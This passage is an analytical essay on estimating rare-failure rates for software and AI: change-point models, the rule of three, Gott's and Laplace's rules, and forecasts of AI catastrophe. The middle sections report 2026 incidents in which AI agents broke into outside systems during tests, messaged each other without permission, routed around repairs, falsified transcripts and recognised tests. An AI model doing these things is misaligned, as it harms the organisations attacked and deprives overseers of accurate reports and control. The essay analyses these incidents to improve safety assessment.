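The standard statistical method for this is the change-point model. Adams and MacKay, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), track the run length, the number of steps since the process last changed. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the hazard rate is the chance that it drops. This hazard is the chance of a change in the process, not of a disaster. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) explains that, given the run length, predictions use only the data since the last change. Because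 the run length is uncertain, the forecast averages over all possible run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a machine jams in 1% of weeks while a certain part is sound and in 20% of weeks once the part has worn out. The part has a 1% chance of wearing out each week. An engineer who starts with a sound part gives a 1% probability that it is worn in the first week. A jam that week raises the probability to 17%, and another the following week raises it to 81%. If the machine never jams, the probability levels off at about 4%, because each quiet week is evidence that the part is sound but the next week brings another chance of wear.

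The rate of change can also be estimated from data. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses a method that treats each step as a trial with the same unknown chance of a change. With a uniform prior on that chance, this is Laplace's rule applied to regime changes instead of disasters, and it gives the defender's demand an exact form.

The answer depends heavily on where the count begins. Suppose a forecaster counts three new sources of extinction risk that appeared before the last five years: nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change and engineered diseases. The chance that another appeared in the last five years is about 1 in 15,000 if the count covers 300,000 years, and about 15% if it covers only the 120 years before those five. If a new source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in its first year, the total extinction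 risk for the next century is 0.03% with the long count and 1.4% with the short one.

The long count assumes that new dangers were as likely to appear in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. The short count seems closer to the right comparison because technology produced all three dangers, but it starts just before the cluster of changes it is meant to measure. Estimating a frequency therefore still raises the question of whether the rate is constant, but for the changes that make disasters possible rather than for the disasters themselves. Both totals also leave out dangers that will begin during the next century, which a full change-point forecast would include.

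*Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) notes that this kind of model also struggles to predict accurately when the rate of change is very small. Human extinction has no equivalent of the machine's jams, because it cannot happen twice, so evidence of a new regime has to be indirect, such as near misses or growth in what a technology can do. Raising the probability that a new danger has begun from 1 in 15,000 to 10% would take evidence about 1,700 times more likely if it had begun than if it had not. Rapid growth in AI capability might provide some of that evidence, but only to the extent that such growth would be surprising if AI were safe.

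The defender could ask for the first-year probability to be justified in the same way. Suppose the three earlier dangers together amount to 200 years of exposure without an extinction. If each had carried a constant hazard of 1 in 100 a year, the chance of no extinction in that time would be 13%. At 1 in 1,000 it would be 82%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 98%. The record is evidence against the highest hazard but barely distinguishes the other two, although the choice between them changes the central estimate from 0.94% to 0.13%.

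## What a failure-free record shows about an AI system

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have to show that failures are extremely rare, often before anyone has seen one. Their methods also apply to an AI system that has passed every test so far.

### The rule of three

If a system has completed n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If p were any higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

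After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, so we can't rule out 3,000 failures in the next million uses. For those million uses, Laplace's rule gives a best estimate of about 1,000 failures and only a 0.1% chance of none. Lowering the bound to one failure per million uses takes three million clean tests. Laplace's rule gives a 95% chance of no failures in a million uses only after 19 million clean tests.

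### Software that must almost never fail

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how anyone could demonstrate the reliability expected of aircraft systems, which was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target is reasonable because, if a system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

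They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, like the atom of unknown half-life. For an observer with no prior opinion about the rate, this assumption leads to Gott's rule, where A is the time the program has run without failing. An even chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer.

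An observer who does have a prior opinion can express it with two numbers, a and b:

Chance of at least t more without failure = ((b + A) / (b + A + t))^a

If a is 1, the prior has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free testing. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants a median of a million hours before the first failure needs a b of 999,000. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the tester must believe almost the whole claim before testing begins.

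Removing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one military program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. After 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

Littlewood and Strigini set two conditions for forecasts based on a failure-free record. The tests must be a representative sample of real use, since a program that is reliable at one site may not be at another. The program must also stay the same, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long period without failure.

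A developer's past successes are only modest evidence that its next system will succeed. If a method has produced five successful systems and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 86% chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of estimate optimistic because the new system may differ from the earlier ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

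Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, but rarely enough to choose a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only what they can justify, then find the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that partial knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains this method for self-driving cars.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car fails at most once per million miles, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails less than once per 100,000 miles. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on one failure per million miles and 10% on a rate just above one per 100,000, the unacceptable rate that takes the most failure-free miles to rule out. The assessor needs about 83,000 failure-free miles, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who started only 50% sure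 of the lower rate would need about 327,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method can make the required testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

Assessors can also give some prior probability to the software having no faults, much as Wrinch and Jeffreys gave weight to an exact law. For each prior probability, the table shows the lowest chance that the software will keep running without failure, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults.

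| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of lasting as long again | Chance of lasting 100 times as long again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 48% | At least 11% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 52% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 91% |
| Gott's rule | 50% | 1% |

Researchers have recently tried to relax the condition that the system stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over from an earlier version of a car's software, provided the assessor can assume that the update is an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a developer starts with little exposure and expands it as failure-free miles accumulate. Staging limits the harm from an early failure but doesn't lower the chance of failure per mile. If each stage has a 90% chance of passing without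 failure, the chance of passing seven in a row is 48%.

### New versions, tools and permissions

AI developers replace their models often. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Under Gott's rule, a model that has run that long without a failure has an even chance of running at least as long again without one. By then, many users may have moved to a new model.

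The next model may behave differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. A newer, unreleased model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons, and the newest model may simply be better. But an assessor who combined the three models' records would be assuming that such differences don't matter.

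A model's behaviour can also change during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines the attack by its agents in July. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents became more likely to communicate without permission and to probe the computer systems around them. A clean record from early in the run would have understated the risk later.

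In the same incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff repaired a compromised internal service in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to reach the internet. Unlike ordinary software, these agents can look for a way around a repair, so a failure-free period after one is even more necessary.

Safeguards can change the failure rate as much as a new model does. In a test OpenAI designed after the attack, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Suppose 1,000 clean runs with those protections put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If removing the protections multiplies the rate by 100, the upper bound without them is 30%.

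New tools and permissions raise the same difficulty. A model with no internet access can't break into an outside company, so its clean record is weak evidence about what it would do with access, unless someone also counts its failed attempts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

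### Recognising tests and searching for failures

Tests represent real use only if a model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 100 of 1,000 failure-free tests are evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, there is no useful bound. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a measure of this problem, the realism win rate, based on how easily transcripts of safety audits can be distinguished from real use. In Claude's break-ins, the models made the opposite mistake by treating real systems as part of a test.

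Adversarial users create a different gap between tests and use. Testers usually sample questions, while attackers search for ones that cause failures. If one question in ten million reliably produces a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 random questions has a 0.01% chance of including it. An attacker who finds that question can make the model fail almost every time by repeating it.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

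A model that doesn't fail during a test may still have come close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use how close it came to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to produce. For each question, they measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, which they call the elicitation probability. This probability is often slightly above zero even when the model almost always refuses a request, so it is hard to give a language model much prior probability of having no faults.

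The method fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, on a scale where the highest values should rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of questions. For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest question in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a probability of 1.7%. The first 1,000 questions would probably produce no harmful response.

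Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in that wider comparison was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the whole distribution instead of its highest values.

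They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, given 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad option more likely than not.

These forecasts get much more from a clean test than the rule of three does, but their largest deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, while developers' models handle billions of questions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore accounts for the larger number of questions in deployment, but not for changes in the kind of question people ask.

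### Copies that fail together

Thousands of copies of an AI model don't necessarily provide thousands of independent trials. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a statistical model with two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure immediately follows another. If that chance is 90%, failures come in clusters with long failure-free stretches between them. A run of 1,000 tests without a failure then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the overall failure rate, ten times the bound for independent tests.

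*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, found strong dependence among OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, we would expect about one to have joined.

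The agents influenced each other through their messages, and many faced the same difficulty. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described a milder version of this problem, in which programs written by separate teams for the same job tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did.

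An assessor who watches 1,200 agents for a day without seeing a failure can't assume this is equivalent to watching one agent for 1,200 days. If the agents would either all fail or all behave well, the day is a single trial, and it rules out only daily failure rates above 95%.

### Failures that nobody had noticed

A record with no known failures may still contain failures that nobody noticed. If observers notice only a fraction d of failures, n trials with no known failure give an upper bound of about 3/(nd) on the true failure rate. For example, if they notice one failure in ten, 1,000 such trials give a bound of about 3%.

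Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April 2026, but the company did not find it until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Six of the runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in a letter to the company that nothing in its account suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

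Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025. In mid-July 2026, an observer who counted 17 months without a known break-in could have used Gott's rule to estimate an even chance of at least 17 more, although a break-in had already happened in April. If the observer had known that failures take three months to come to light, only the first 14 months would have counted as clean, and the rule would have given an 18% chance that a failure had already happened.

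OpenAI staff saw warning signs but did not recognise how serious they were. The company's technical report says that an internal team noticed agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to similar activity but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

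Better monitoring makes a clean record more informative. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. Pre-release tests can also miss problems. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment of its own incidents that such testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

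These incidents are not evidence that the companies' public products fail at the same rate, because both companies had switched off some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but that depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to prevent help with biological weapons were not active on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A lack of known misuse in that period would not show that the filters worked.

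Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protections. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same attempt once in a million. But if an AI agent that gets past the first barrier has an even chance of getting past the second, both will fail once in 2,000 attempts.

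## What the rules say about advanced AI

Gott's rule uses the age of something that has lasted, and people who argue about AI can choose things of very different ages. Someone who expects no disaster can point to the 300,000 years humans have survived, while someone who expects rapid change can point to the roughly seven years in which AI systems have improved quickly as developers trained them with more computing power, a trend researchers call scaling. The table applies the rule to four records.

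| What has lasted | Age in years | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Humankind | 300,000 | 0.003% |
| The period since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war | 81 | 11% |
| The AI scaling trend | 7 | 59% |
| The period since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe | 4 | 71% |

The highest figure is more than 20,000 times the lowest, although all four come from the same formula. The endings would also have different implications, since an end to the scaling trend would reassure many people who worry about AI, while an end to the period without a catastrophe would confirm their fears.

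The top and bottom rows are also hard to believe together. If an AI catastrophe has a 71% chance of happening within ten years, and human extinction from any cause has a 0.003% chance, then at most about one such catastrophe in 21,000 could kill everyone. Neither record contains evidence about how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

Humankind's record is long, but most of it comes from before anyone built AI. As the calculation with a possible new danger showed, even a 10% chance that the old record no longer applies can account for almost all of the estimated risk. ChatGPT's record covers the right period, but it is very short.

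### Four years without a catastrophe

If an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills at least a million people, none has happened in the roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gott's rule therefore gives a 71% chance of one in the next ten years. One month after the release, the rule would have given an even chance of a catastrophe within another month and a 99% chance within ten years. Hardly anyone worried about AI at the time thought a catastrophe was that likely.

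Davidson's correction replaces this starting assumption with a first-trial probability of 1/M, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year. After four years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next ten years is 10/(M + 13), compared with 10/(M + 9) at the start of the first year.

| Chance of a catastrophe in the first year | Next ten years, ignoring the record | Next ten years, after four quiet years |
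|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 91% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Four years without a catastrophe hardly change the forecast unless the first-year probability is very high. The 71% is no reason for alarm, because it comes from an assumption that almost nobody would accept. But the same table also shows that the four years offer little reassurance. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, four years without one would be 96% likely.

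The length of the record also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If an AI agent breaking into an outside company's systems without permission counted, the record would have ended with the incidents of 2026, and the new one would be only months long.

### Alexander's argument that progress will continue

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress by saying that all exponential growth eventually levels off, forming a curve called a sigmoid. Alexander accepts that AI progress must slow down at some point, but he denies that anyone can infer from this when it will.

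He gives three examples of forecasters who expected a trend to slow too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and official energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's measurements of AI time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model's time horizon was well above their curve.

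Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it, as an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a particular kind of jet engine. When nobody understands the process, he recommends the Lindy effect, which he calls Lindy's Law. Many people date the scaling era from 2019, so he expects the trend to last about another seven years. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, which is what Gott's rule gives for a seven-year-old trend (2/(7 + 2)). The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander says he doesn't know what that would mean for AI.

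This is a good answer to someone whose only argument is that all trends end. That person has given no reason to expect the end this year instead of in ten years, and the rule makes an immediate end fairly unlikely. Anyone who has such a reason, such as a limit on electricity or training data, is making a different argument.

The three examples are weaker support for the 22%. Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts are right. His post also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody would pay for a faster design. Testing the rule would require a list of growth trends that had lasted at least seven years, including those that ended soon after. If the rule is right, about 78% of them should have reached nine years.

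### Does a trend have a lifespan?

Some readers doubt that the rule applies to trends at all. In *The sigmoids won't save you*, an online discussion of the post, one commenter objects to applying the rule "as if trends are static objects". On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* contains a more general argument that extrapolating a trend requires an explanation of its cause. For example, extrapolating a car's acceleration would suggest that it will eventually exceed the speed of light, but nobody expects this because people know something about how cars work.

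The date a trend ends, unlike the date a book goes out of print, depends on how someone describes the trend. In Alexander's version of the rule, a trend nobody understands should keep its shape for about as long as it has already had it. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in pace after October 2025 would be a problem for this version if it counts as a change of shape. The present trend would then be only about a year old, and the rule would give a 67% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so even if the trend is likely to end, progress isn't necessarily likely to slow.

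The answer also depends on whether the trend's age is the number of years it has lasted or the amount of computing used so far. Suppose the total computing that developers have used to train AI triples every year, so that in two years it will be nine times what it is now. With age measured in computing, Gott's rule gives the trend a 1/9 chance, or 11%, of lasting that long. With age measured in years, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance, or 78%. Switching from years to months never changes the rule's answer, but switching from years to computing does, because each new year uses more computing than all the earlier ones together.

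The better measure depends on what would stop the trend. A war or a new law could come in any year, so it makes sense to count years for these dangers. A shortage of chips, electricity or money becomes more likely as developers use more of them. If the amount of computing tripled every year, it would be 2,187 times as large after another seven years. If the price of computing stayed the same, a company that spends $1 billion on its largest training run today would then need to spend about $2.2 trillion.

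Breaking the trend into parts changes the answer again. AI progress might depend on more computing power, more training data and new ideas, each of which has kept coming for seven years. Under Gott's rule, each has a 78% chance of continuing for two more years. If progress needs all three and they are independent, it has a 47% chance of continuing that long. Weatherson raised the same problem using the example of two plays. A defender of the rule can reply that progress doesn't need all three, since new ideas might make up for a lack of data, but this reply relies on knowledge of how AI progress works, which the rule was supposed to do without.

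A trend can also affect how many people notice it. Suppose the number of people who hear about a trend doubles every year for ten years, and then the trend stops. About half of them hear about it in the final year. Gott's rule would give these people an even chance that the trend lasts at least nine more years, though it has less than one year left. Interest in AI has likewise grown along with AI systems.

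Even after these objections, the 22% is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that AI has improved for seven years, but most people who argue about AI know more than that. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. That is a time scale, and Caves recommended Gott's rule only when nobody could identify one. Alexander is fair to challenge sceptics to present a model or accept the rule, but models are also better evidence for his own side than the rule is.

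### How long until a new paradigm?

Some sceptics argue that large language models can never become AGI and that a new paradigm, or basic approach, will be needed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, that AGI need not be far away even if they are right.

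Alexander dates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017, and modern deep learning to 2010. Gott's rule then gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as important as the transformer, and sixteen for one as important as deep learning. The rule also gives a 25% chance that an event happens within a third of the time already elapsed. That is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning, so Alexander gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years.

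The estimate depends on which discoveries count as paradigms. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early type of neural network) in 1967, training on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a record with r events, (A/(A + t))^r, can use several of these dates at once. It gives a 9% chance of a new paradigm within three years if we count from 1967, with deep learning and the transformer as the two later events, and 44% if we count from 2017, with the advances of 2022 and 2024 as the later events.

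Alexander considers whether new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He answers that fields usually gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. He therefore thinks the next paradigm will probably arrive sooner than the rule implies. This may be right, but the argument depends on the growth in researchers rather than on elapsed time, so it would support a short wait even if the last paradigm were fifty years old.

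The next paradigm also might not be enough for AGI. If it has an even chance, the 25% falls to about 13%. Alexander's reply to another possible delay is more persuasive. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he attributes most of that time to building larger systems, and developers now have the computing power to test a new idea at full size.

### What forecasters expect

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and domain experts estimated the risk of human extinction. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median estimates for extinction caused by AI were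 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Inverting Gott's rule gives the length of past record that would produce the forecasters' probabilities. From 2022 to 2100 is 78 years, so for the superforecasters the age A must satisfy 78/(A + 78) = 0.0038, which gives about 20,000 years. For the AI experts it gives about 2,500 years. These ages only restate the forecasts in the rule's terms, since the forecasters did not work out their answers this way.

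Humankind's record of 300,000 years gives a 0.026% chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' figure for AI alone was about 15 times as high, so they were not simply relying on the age of humankind. A record of 5,000 years, roughly the length of written history, gives 1.5%, which lies between the two groups' figures.

The same numbers also match a danger that began in 2022. Under Davidson's formula, a first-year probability of about 1 in 20,000 gives the superforecasters' 0.38%, and about 1 in 2,500 gives the experts' 3%. So a forecaster could reach 0.38% by believing either that AI changes little or that it is a new danger with a very low chance of killing everyone.

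Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In a comment on the announcement, a member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions or had already considered them. The experts and superforecasters also differed in their involvement with the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

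Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that some of them had never heard the arguments about AI and had too many other questions to consider. In the institute's 2023 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people more time and had them discuss only AI. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

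A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Gott's rule would give the final figures for things that had already lasted about 64,000 years and 300 years.

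The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly resembles a persistence prior, but they still expected AI to improve. Their median chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. However, they expected human control to last much longer, with a median date of 2450 for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

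Several of their reasons had nothing to do with past durations. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Some argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. These claims are about how a catastrophe would happen, so they have to be judged on evidence other than the age of humankind.

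The two sides were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. No single record length gives both the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years and their 0.12% by 2100. Some of the difference is because the questions cover different harms, but Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the sceptics spread the risk more evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

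The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. One of the most informative questions in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even the best question the two sides identified was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The break-ins of 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though they did not show AI surviving an attempt to shut it down.

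By mid-2025, some of the original tournament's short-term forecasts could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. A better record is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure, though it is a common one. This doesn't show that the experts' higher figure is right, because accuracy over three years may reveal little about accuracy over 78.

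Another sceptical argument uses past predictions instead of past years. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asks believers in imminent AGI to compare their forecasts with the many earlier ones that wrongly predicted doom or a new technology by a certain date. The comparison helps us judge how much to trust confident forecasters, but it does not produce a very low risk. If 100 predictions of doom have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%, which is higher than the sceptics' 0.12%. Reaching 0.12% would take about 830 failed predictions, each as credible as the present one.

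### Counting inventions instead of years

A forecaster who thinks that years are the wrong trials for AI can treat each new technology as a trial instead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

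If the draws are exchangeable, Laplace's rule gives the next invention a 1/(n + 2) chance of being black after n that were not. That is 1.9% after 50 major technologies and 0.01% after 10,000 inventions of all sizes. Choosing which inventions to count looks like the problem of choosing between days and years, and it has a similar solution. Someone who counts smaller inventions lowers the chance for each draw but also expects more draws.

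If the next ten years produce a tenth as many inventions as all of history, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one black ball in that time at about 9%, whether the past total is a thousand inventions or a million. Gott's rule puts the chance of humankind ending in the same period at 0.003%. The first figure is much higher because inventions have come much faster in recent times than in the Stone Age, so a decade now accounts for a much larger share of all inventions than of all years.

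The 9% assumes that the first invention had a one-half chance of being a black ball, the same starting assumption behind Laplace's other forecasts for new things. If that chance was instead 1 in 10,000, then after 1,000 inventions without a black ball, the chance of one in the next 100 falls to 0.9%.

Inventions also may not resemble draws from one urn, because their order matters. It is much harder to believe that pottery could have destroyed civilisation than that an engineered disease could. Early inventions gave people too little power to destroy everyone, so most of the draws in the clean record could hardly have been black. A forecaster could count only technologies powerful enough to threaten the species, but there have been very few of those. If there have been three, the rule gives the next one a 1/5 chance of being black, and nearly all of that estimate comes from the prior.

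People also choose what to invent, unlike someone drawing balls from an urn without looking. They can delay a technology that looks dangerous or develop a defence before it arrives. But they sometimes can't tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven. Real bombs need materials that are hard to produce, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the work. He takes this as a sign that luck as well as caution explains the clean record.

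A ball's colour may also not be clear when it is drawn. Nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation in 81 years, but they still could, and a technology that is safe in one society may be fatal in another. Counting each past invention as a completed trial assumes that its dangers are over. AI fits this model especially poorly because developers keep changing it, so today's language models and a future system that outperforms every human could count as one draw or as dozens.

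### Is any reference class good enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of this kind should guide policy. They say a forecast can be based on similar past events, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. For extinction caused by AI, they find no suitable class of past events and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. They don't think a forecaster's skill at ordinary questions carries over to events that are unique or extremely rare.

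The tournament figures support their point about testing. The superforecasters put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. If no such extinction happens, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. It would take about 100 similar cases without an extinction to favour them by 14 to 1, and there is only one case.

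Their objection applies equally to low estimates. If no reference class supports an estimate of 20%, none supports 0.003% either, because someone who says the risk is too small to matter has also chosen a reference class, usually humankind's long survival or earlier warnings that proved wrong.

A common reply is that decisions need a probability even when the evidence for it is poor. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth 10,000 times what the precaution costs. The precaution is then worthwhile if the chance is above 0.02%. A government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to adopt or reject the precaution, and if it rejects it as too expensive, it implicitly treats the chance as lower than that.

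Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including estimates that the risk is negligible. In this example, governments may not need to settle on a number, because the median estimates of the superforecasters, the AI experts and both groups in the 2023 study are all above 0.02%. One of the sceptics in that study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high".

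Agreement is harder when a precaution is expensive. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth only 100 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold rises to 2%. The AI experts and the concerned group would then accept the precaution, while the superforecasters and the sceptics would reject it. Neither Gott's rule nor Laplace's can settle the disagreement, because both can give figures above or below 2%, depending on which of the records that people cite is used.
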